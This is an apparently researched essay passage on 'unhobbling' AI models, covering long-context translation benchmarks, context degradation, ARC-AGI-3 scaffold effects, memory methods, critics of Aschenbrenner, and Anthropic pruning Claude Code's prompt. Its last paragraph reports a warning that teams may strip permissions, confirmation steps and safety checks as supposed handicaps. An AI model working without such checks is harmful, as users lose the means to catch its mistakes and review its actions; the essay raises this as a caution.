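In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) put a 373-page grammar into a prompt, and it took up more than 300,000 tokens. A million-token context window would therefore hold about three such books. It would not hold the average SWE-bench project, whose 438,000 lines would take up over four million tokens at roughly ten tokens a line. The company's documents and messages would add to that total.

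The employee also remembers all this on the second day, while the model has to be given it again for every new task. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a standard price of $10 per million input tokens, so a request that fills the window costs about $10 for input alone. (OpenAI has separate rates for text cached from earlier requests.) Much of what people learn in their first month also isn't written down, because they pick it up by doing the work and having colleagues correct them.

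### A language learned from a book

The essay's main example of long context is Gemini 1.5 Pro learning to translate into Kalamang. The language has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the internet, so the model can't have learned it in pre-training. A benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book supplies a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and about 400 sentence pairs. The model gets these in its prompt and translates new sentences with no change to its weights.

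The benchmark uses a measure called ChrF, which compares short sequences of letters in the translation with those in a reference translation and gives a score out of 100. Shaw and colleagues list the published results for English into Kalamang:

| Translator | ChrF |
|---|---|
| Best system in the original benchmark paper | 45.8 |
| A person using the same materials | 57.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.1 |

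They also repeated the test on Gemini 1.5 Pro and got 59.0.

The person was Garrett Tanzer, the benchmark's first author. According to NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT*, he read the grammar for more than ten hours, then spent several weeks on the translations, with access to the sentence pairs and the internet. So "human-level" here means the level of a diligent beginner. Google's announcement, *Our next-generation model*, is worded carefully enough, putting Gemini "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content".

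Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) criticized this test in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The test used only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and Google had the human translator rate their own translations alongside the model's.

In their own experiment, they tested the grammar book's example sentences and explanations separately, using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored it with ChrF++, which also takes word order into account, so the numbers aren't comparable with those above. The model scored 11.0 with no materials and 34.4 with the whole book. It scored 33.7 with only the example sentences and their word-by-word notes, which were less than a quarter as long as the book, and 22.6 with only the explanations. Shaw and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4.1. It scored 44.7 ChrF with only the grammar, 56.7 with only sentence pairs and 58.2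 with both, and the difference between the last two is well within the margin of error.

So the model was learning mostly from examples, much as language models had since GPT-3, and got little from the grammar chapters. The Kalamang result is therefore weaker evidence for million-token windows than it looks, because most of the useful material would fit in a much smaller window. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also a different model from the ones that had scored 45.8 or less, so the improvement doesn't show how much the window contributed.

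Shaw and colleagues then tried longer, more natural sentences with Kanuri, a language with about 9.7 million speakers and few digital resources. With a dictionary and sentence pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 on sentences built around dictionary words, up from 13.6 without them. A linguist who worked from the dictionary and the full grammar scored 19.3. The model again did about as well as a trained person, but neither translated well. If the onboarding problem is similar, the documents may limit performance, however much of them the model can read.

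### Two categories at once

Gemini already had a latent ability to learn from examples, but its knowledge of Kalamang came from the prompt, much as a model with a browser gets today's news from the web. Giving a model a book to read requires no training and fits Aschenbrenner's definition about as well as giving it tools does.

Making the context window long enough for a book usually requires changes to a model's architecture and training, which count as improving the base model rather than unhobbling it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's window, for example, arrived as part of a new model. Some methods are less demanding. *SIEVE* (2026) extends a model's window in its experiments with RoPE scaling, which adjusts how the model encodes the position of each token.

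The essay's own argument for long context also suggests classifying it under algorithmic efficiency. Aschenbrenner wrote that a small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant context can outperform a much larger one with only 4,000. His footnote bases this on a Google graph that compares how well Gemini 1.5 Pro and the cheaper Flash predict text as they see more of it. On that measure, context can replace compute, since both improve next-token prediction.

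The substitution stops working when the missing text is private. A model could not learn from any amount of pre-training what a particular team agreed last Tuesday, so even a larger model would need that context. It makes more sense to treat long context as two items. Building a longer window is mostly an improvement to the base model, and the growth from 2,000 tokens to a million measures that part. Filling the window with what a particular job requires is unhobbling, and its value depends on how well the model uses what it reads.

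### What happens as the window fills

Models often use long contexts badly. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that their answers became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells software for finding the right passages to put in a prompt, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but academic work has found similar problems.

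Language models can answer less accurately when the input is long, even if they can find the relevant passage. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant text in between. They separately asked the model to recite the problem. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

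Distracting filler was only part of the problem. In one example, Du and colleagues stated that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, then added 25,000 blank spaces. The model repeated the equations correctly and calculated that x2 was 100, but then concluded that x3 couldn't be found because x2 was unknown.

Larger models of the time were mostly less affected. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems and 1 point on general knowledge, while Gemini improved by 6 points on the maths. Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on general knowledge, so far out of line with the other results that something more specific may have gone wrong. Du and colleagues also found that the model could first copy out the relevant text and then answer from the copy, so that it again works on a short problem. This raised GPT-4o's score on a long-context benchmark by up to 4% through prompting alone.

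They also hid the filler from the model completely, while leaving the question as far from the evidence as before. Accuracy still fell, and they concluded that length alone lowers it. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for retrieval. Liu placed a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of text and asked for the code. With neutral filler, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right at least 96% of the time at every length. With filler in the same format as the statement, such as codes for other things and rival codes for the river, it was right only 11% to 21% of the time.

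The explanation lies in how a model divides its attention. The share that goes to the relevant text is

share = *e*<sup>s</sup> / (*e*<sup>s</sup> + Σ *e*<sup>s<sub>j</sub></sup>)

where *s* is the score of the relevant text and the *s<sub>j</sub>* are the scores of everything else. To take made-up numbers, suppose *e*<sup>s</sup> is 1,000 and each of 30,000 neutral tokens adds 0.01. Together they add only 300, and the relevant text keeps 77% of the attention. Three rival statements that count for 1,000 each would cut its share to 23%. Liu measured these shares and found that they predicted errors far better than length did.

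Liu thinks hiding the filler creates a gap in the position numbers that was absent from the model's training. In this retrieval task, hidden filler lowered the small model's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler left visible did not lower it at all. But Liu tested retrieval only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and found that blank spaces hurt performance on general-knowledge questions. Length may still harm reasoning even if it doesn't harm retrieval.

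This matters for onboarding because a company's files are full of conflicting statements, such as old price lists, three drafts of the same policy, and a meeting note that reverses last month's. Putting all the files in the context window and relying on the model to resolve the conflicts comes close to Liu's worst case.

The best models have improved quickly at this sort of task. In MRCR v2, a model has to give the answer to one of several very similar requests hidden in a long conversation. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists scores as of March 2026 for the version with eight such requests. Opus 4.6 got 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% at a million tokens, and GPT-5.4 got 36.6% at lengths between 512,000 and a million, so a model's advertised context window was a poor guide to how well it could use that much text. In September OpenAI reported 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in that same range, up from 73.8%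 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own figures, and they measure whether a model finds the right text, which didn't guarantee a right answer in Du and colleagues' experiments.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

A long task can outgrow any context window, and the scaffold then determines what the model keeps. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much this can matter. The model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. It scores higher the fewer moves it needs compared with people, who can solve all of the games.

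ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for Astra in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold is the same for every company's models and carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's own context management, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and summarises the history when the conversation gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

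| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. The gap is 36 points when both are measured at maximum effort and 45 points when both are measured at high effort. The better runs were also cheaper, costing about $17,000 instead of $26,000 at maximum effort.

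OpenAI had explained the likely cause of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and replacing the cut-off with compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

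This explanation also fits Astra's results. In the standard scaffold, Astra does much better at maximum effort than at low effort, perhaps because longer thinking makes up for some of the reasoning it has lost. When its reasoning is preserved, effort makes almost no difference.

This is about as pure a case of unhobbling as chain of thought, since the weights stayed the same and the model got no new information about the games. But the benchmark's own scaffold had imposed the handicap. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and ChatGPT and Codex already kept that reasoning. The 36 points therefore measure how much Astra loses when a scaffold discards its earlier reasoning, and people using OpenAI's own products gained nothing when ARC Prize restored it.

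The choice of scaffold doesn't account for most of the progress since Sol, either. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the widely quoted comparison of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes the two scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, the new model raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a larger gain than the adapter then added.

The scores are also weak evidence about other kinds of work. On programming tasks, good scaffolds differ by only a few points. ARC-AGI-3 may be unusually sensitive to the choice of scaffold because a player has to learn everything it needs from its own earlier moves, whereas a programmer who forgets something can open the file again. As ARC Prize describes them, both scaffolds manage what Astra keeps while it plays a game, so these results don't test the separate ability to carry lessons into next month's work.

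### Notes or new weights

Products have moved some way towards memory by keeping better notes. Each compaction loses details, such as why an attempted fix failed. OpenAI launched Astra with an experimental option in Codex that lets the model keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything it didn't write down. This resembles the memory retrieval in the 2023 survey. OpenAI presents the option as a way to get through long sessions, so it is still closer to a longer context window than to a colleague's memory of the past year.

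Notes of this kind are easy to read, correct and delete. But they only help if the model finds the right one and puts it back in the context window, where it competes with everything else. They also don't make the model more skilled, whereas an employee who has filed a hundred expense reports no longer needs to look up how to do it.

Aschenbrenner described this problem in a footnote, as a "missing middle" between pre-training and what a model picks up from its prompt. People who study a textbook turn what they read into lasting skill through practice, but models had no equivalent way to move what they learned "back to the weights". He mentioned synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning as attempts to provide one. The footnote is in his discussion of the shortage of training data, under algorithmic efficiency, and his section on unhobbling never refers back to it.

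Fine-tuning can build a narrow skill into a model's weights. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a small translation model on the sentence pairs from the Kalamang grammar. When translating into Kalamang, it scored within 0.2 points of Gemini 1.5 Flash with the whole book in its prompt. But it was a specialist model trained on neatly paired examples, and a company's documents rarely come in that form. Fine-tuning is also a doubtful way to add facts, because there is evidence that it can make models hallucinate more.

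Researchers have since used Kalamang to test more general methods. *Cartridges* (2025) proposes compact stored versions of long texts, made by a process it calls "self-study", and *SIEVE* aims to store what a text teaches in a model's parameters, using only a few examples. Both are much closer to the idea in Aschenbrenner's footnote than to the longer context window he describes. If memory works this way, a company that wants a model to learn the company's habits will need its own trained additions to that model, and someone will have to retest those additions each time the model learns something.

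## How other writers used and disputed the category

Some of Aschenbrenner's critics thought that models' failure to learn on the job was the real obstacle to AGI and that most of his remedies didn't address it. Others objected to unhobbling as a category, because nobody could measure it or because people could use it to excuse almost any failure. The word spread anyway, though people didn't always use it for the same thing. In 2024 it had included building programs around models, but by 2026 engineers at Anthropic were using it for deleting instructions from such programs.

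### Orders of magnitude of what?

One critic called the essay's OOMs a "made-up unit". Aschenbrenner used them to measure computing power, better algorithms (including unhobbling) and what models can do, and the critic often couldn't tell which he meant. His graph also puts labels such as "Preschooler" beside the curve, so a reader can easily assume that ten times more compute is equivalent to a few more years of school.

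A commenter replied by quoting the essay's three-part division and explaining how to express each part in terms of training compute. For unhobbling, the measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Like Aschenbrenner, the commenter granted that this part is "hand-wavy and hard to measure", but added that something hard to measure can still be real.

The critic then accepted that chain of thought and scaffolding improve models, but did not think that they make models exponentially better or that such gains can continue, and concluded that orders of magnitude are the wrong unit. That doesn't quite follow, because a method that improves a model as much as ten times the compute would is worth one order of magnitude even if nobody invents another. But whether the gains can continue is a good question, because for unhobbling Aschenbrenner had only a list of inventions and no trend to extend to 2027.

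One detailed summary attributed Aschenbrenner's forecast of 3 to 6 orders of magnitude to budgets, Moore's law, algorithmic gains and "scaffolding/tool-use/unhobbling", although he had left unhobbling out of that sum. It also put test-time compute under computing power, where he had treated it as something to unlock.

Epoch AI has since shown that the commenter's definition is usable by applying it to reasoning models, with broadly similar results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It estimated a roughly tenfold gain on the benchmarks it used, and thought this was plausibly bigger than the gain from mixture-of-experts, or even from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. A single unhobbling may therefore have produced a bigger gain than one of the main items in Aschenbrenner's second driver. However, Epoch AI's range spans 2 OOMs, which would add a lot of uncertainty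 to a four-year forecast of 3 to 6 OOMs.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that separate straight lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models best fit progress across three measures of capability. There was a jump between the two lines, and the one for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. If that is right, reasoning models brought faster progress as well as a one-off gain. But several other accelerating curves also fit the individual measures well, and a fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration.

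The timing also makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from unhobbling. Within the same few months, developers started using more compute for each answer, did more reinforcement learning in post-training, and had models write out their reasoning.

### A claim that is hard to disprove

The same critic had a more serious objection to Aschenbrenner's comparison of GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. Because Aschenbrenner put most of GPT-4's limitations down to hobbling, he can explain any failure at a task a teenager finds easy by saying that the intelligence is there and something is holding it back. The critic called this "plausible deniability" and said the school labels describe imaginary versions of the GPT models with the handicaps removed, not the real models.

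The critic applied the claim to AI research, which Aschenbrenner had called "fairly straightforward". If he is right about that, and GPT-4 is as clever as a high-schooler, then ten thousand copies of it should be able to try simple ideas until some work. In 2024 they couldn't, and the critic expected Aschenbrenner to blame hobbling again.

Scaffolding has the same problem. In a separate debate about whether language models can reason generally, a commenter was more than 95% confident that scaffolding would get them to AGI, partly because people could call whatever worked "scaffolding" afterwards, even if it took another major breakthrough. With a definition that loose, the prediction can't fail, so it gives readers no idea what to expect.

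The sceptic in that debate responded with a narrower definition, in which a scaffold is a system around the model that supplies some combination of goals, memory and tools, with an outer loop that calls the model. The definition puts tools that the model itself calls in a separate category and excludes breakthroughs that produce a better model. This makes it possible to prove claims about scaffolding wrong. It would also exclude much of the progress in coding agents since 2024, since moving to a newer model has often helped more than moving to a fuller scaffold.

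The sceptic also reviewed Aschenbrenner's list of past achievements, and argued that RLHF was unlikely to fix basic problems with reasoning, that longer context did roughly the same job as a scaffold, and that "posttraining improvements" was "too vague to really evaluate". The last complaint is hard to answer, because outsiders couldn't tell what the improvements to GPT-4 were. The judgement on RLHF is reasonable for the method as OpenAI used it on InstructGPT, but not for the later kind of reinforcement learning behind o1.

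The sceptic also argued from experience, having thought a year earlier that language models were smart and general and lacked only goals and long-term memory. People then added both, and the results weren't very good. The models also failed at tasks that seemed basic for something so clever. The sceptic began to doubt the first impression, but admitted that this wasn't really a coherent argument.

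I'd put it more strongly than that.

If engineers remove a supposed handicap and the model still can't do the job, that is evidence, though not proof, that the ability was never there, since a different fix might work. But a claim of hobbling can be tested once it specifies the model, the handicap and the fix. The chain-of-thought experiments specified all three and showed which models had a latent ability that could be released. Nobody could test GPT-4's supposed ability to do months of research this way, because nobody had a fix to try.

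### Obvious handicaps without obvious fixes

Another sceptic doubted that Aschenbrenner's three steps (long context, longer thinking and computer access) would turn a chatbot into an agent. Long context windows already existed and had helped less than the sceptic expected. In a coding assistant, they mostly saved users from moving the relevant code next to the cursor. In the sceptic's view, the deeper problem was that models couldn't keep track of what they were doing while they wrote, which would limit the benefit of giving them a whole computer.

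So the whole argument depended on longer thinking, which the sceptic called both its weakest part and its most essential. Aschenbrenner proposed letting a model write far more tokens while keeping it on track, but nobody knew how to keep it on track. The sceptic didn't think the new kind of training in Aschenbrenner's footnote followed from current progress.

One reply was that several copies of a model could work together, as in a fairly simple Microsoft system that was then leading GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Stronger evidence against the sceptic came in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. The sceptic added a note that month conceding that more thinking time could produce reasoning ability. The sceptic also guessed that Aschenbrenner had known more than he could say, but did not withdraw the doubts about long context or computer use.

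Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, raised related objections in August 2024, for an audience of policymakers:

- Access to a tool doesn't teach a model when to use it or which results to trust.
- Chain of thought works only if the model picks the right intermediate questions and answers each one correctly.
- RLHF had improved models, but there was no reason to expect it to end hallucinations (made-up statements that look plausible) or to handle the long tail of unusual cases.

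He also noticed how often Aschenbrenner's case for future unhobbling rests on phrases such as "It could" and "It actually seems possible that".

The point about tools has held up well, since models needed special training as well as access to use computers. The point about wording is also fair, since Aschenbrenner was describing methods that didn't exist yet. Kannegieter's broader claim that language models "can't reason" has held up less well. He cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best system then scored 43% and people averaged 84%. In July 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on its first version.

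He allowed that the laboratories might have secret breakthroughs, but noted that OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had said its internal models weren't far ahead of the public ones. OpenAI released o1 the following month. His worry about hallucinations is harder to dismiss, because when an AI does research in which each experiment builds on the last, one invented result can ruin months of work.

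A software developer who wrote about the path to AGI in August 2025 challenged the word "obvious". He was sure that current models lacked something but couldn't say what. Memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight were all debatable candidates. He compared this to the computer graphics conferences he used to attend, where the films looked completely real to him every year. A year later, after someone had worked out how to simulate moving hair, he laughed at how crude the old hair had been. By this analogy, people may not notice what a model lacks until they see one that has it.

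His best example was learning. In his words, everything that current models do, "they do in their first hour on the job". He doubted that a longer context window would solve this problem, which is close to Aschenbrenner's onboarding problem. Training on long projects also looked difficult, because a model learns roughly one bit of information per attempt if the developer records only success or failure. That is workable for a task that takes a minute, but a month-long project would provide only one bit a month.

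Splitting the project into small tasks would give faster feedback, but it would lose what a programmer learns about the whole system by finishing one part of it. Twenty such lessons may lead to a new design. If a separate agent does each part and then loses its memory, nobody accumulates those lessons.

A commenter replied that these were differences of degree, because models could already learn continuously and consolidate memories, and although the best methods worked poorly, they were improving. The developer suspected that some of that improvement would never reach the goal, like climbing a ladder to get closer to the moon. He had also cited ARC puzzles as evidence that models learn little from a few new examples, which the commenter disputed at the time. His remark that models still struggled with ARC-AGI-3 is now out of date, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it even in the less favourable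 scaffold.

Aschenbrenner had listed the lack of long-term memory himself. His mistake, if he made one, was to assume that engineers could soon remove such an obvious handicap. The developer reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said at the launch of GPT-5 that AGI would arrive when models could learn continuously. Fourteen months after the essay, Altman still considered this the ability that models lacked for AGI.

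### Other names for the same gains

Readers who took "unlocking" literally wanted a narrower category. The critic of the OOMs objected that longer context and post-training usually require training a new model rather than unlocking an old one. The Center for AI Policy used the wider sense when it wrote that OpenAI had "unhobbled" o1, whose reasoning came from a new kind of training. In this sense, the word meant a large gain that came from something other than pre-training, whether or not the base model already had the ability.

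People who measure these gains have often used other terms. METR wrote about "elicitation" before Aschenbrenner's essay came out, and Fulcrum still called agents "under-elicited" in 2026. Both were interested in what a given model can do with more help. Lifland, Becker and Campos kept the name "post-training enhancements", which covers tools and training without implying that anything was held back. Epoch AI called the gain from reasoning models an "algorithmic improvement", which would cover both Aschenbrenner's second and third drivers.

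### From hobbled models to hobbled products

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) has the heading "Unhobbling Claude". For newer models such as Claude Opus 5, Anthropic had deleted over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the program sends to the model. It found that it had been "overconstraining" Claude Code. For example, a single request might tell the model both to leave suitable documentation and not to add comments, so the model had to work out which instruction to follow.

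The old prompt told Claude to write no code comments by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic accepted that this rule would sometimes be wrong because, without it, earlier models often wrote incorrect comments. The rule got in the way of the next generation of models, whose prompt just asks for code that reads like the code around it. In the 2024 sense, a developer unhobbles a model by adding a good scaffold, but here Anthropic did it by removing part of one.

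There is little evidence that Claude Code's old prompt was holding the new models back. Anthropic reports "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations, but no higher score, so the result shows only that the deleted text had become unnecessary. The headline of The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* overstates that result. Liu and Han's comparison of scaffolds also suggests that long instructions now make little difference to Opus 5.5 either way.

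The AI Corner quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, on the thinking behind the change. He distinguishes cases where a model can do something but no product lets it, which the newsletter calls "product overhang", from cases where "the product gets in the way", which his team calls hobbling. In his example of an overhang, Claude turned out to be able to draw portraits and landscapes with a programming library for images, although nobody had trained it to draw. Jack Clark had this kind of undiscovered ability in mind in 2023.

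Two other examples involve what Aschenbrenner would have called giving the model tools. According to the newsletter, models could already write whole files while most products offered only single-line suggestions or a chat window, and Claude Code closed the gap by giving the model a terminal. When Cherny wanted Claude to rewrite a desktop app, he first had to give it access to a Mac and an empty code repository.

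The newsletter also makes the new approach sound simpler than it is. One of its main examples is a single short prompt that led Opus 5 to rewrite Bun, the software that Claude Code runs on, in another programming language in 11 days. But the rewrite used plenty of scaffolding. The prompt started a workflow with thousands of agents, in which some agents can check the work of others. Large existing test suites showed whether the new code worked, and people gave some guidance along the way.

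This use of the word still refers to releasing ability that a model already has, but the handicap is in the product. The newsletter recommends building "an unhobbled product". A company can fix such a handicap by editing a prompt or changing an interface, without new training. This is a much smaller claim than Aschenbrenner's, and a company can test it by removing the restriction and running the product again.

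Envisioning warns that a team that regards every limit as hobbling may also remove permissions, confirmation steps and safety checks on the grounds that the model doesn't need them. Users may still need them to catch mistakes and to see afterwards what the model did. A test that measures only how many tasks the model completes would count removing them as an improvement.
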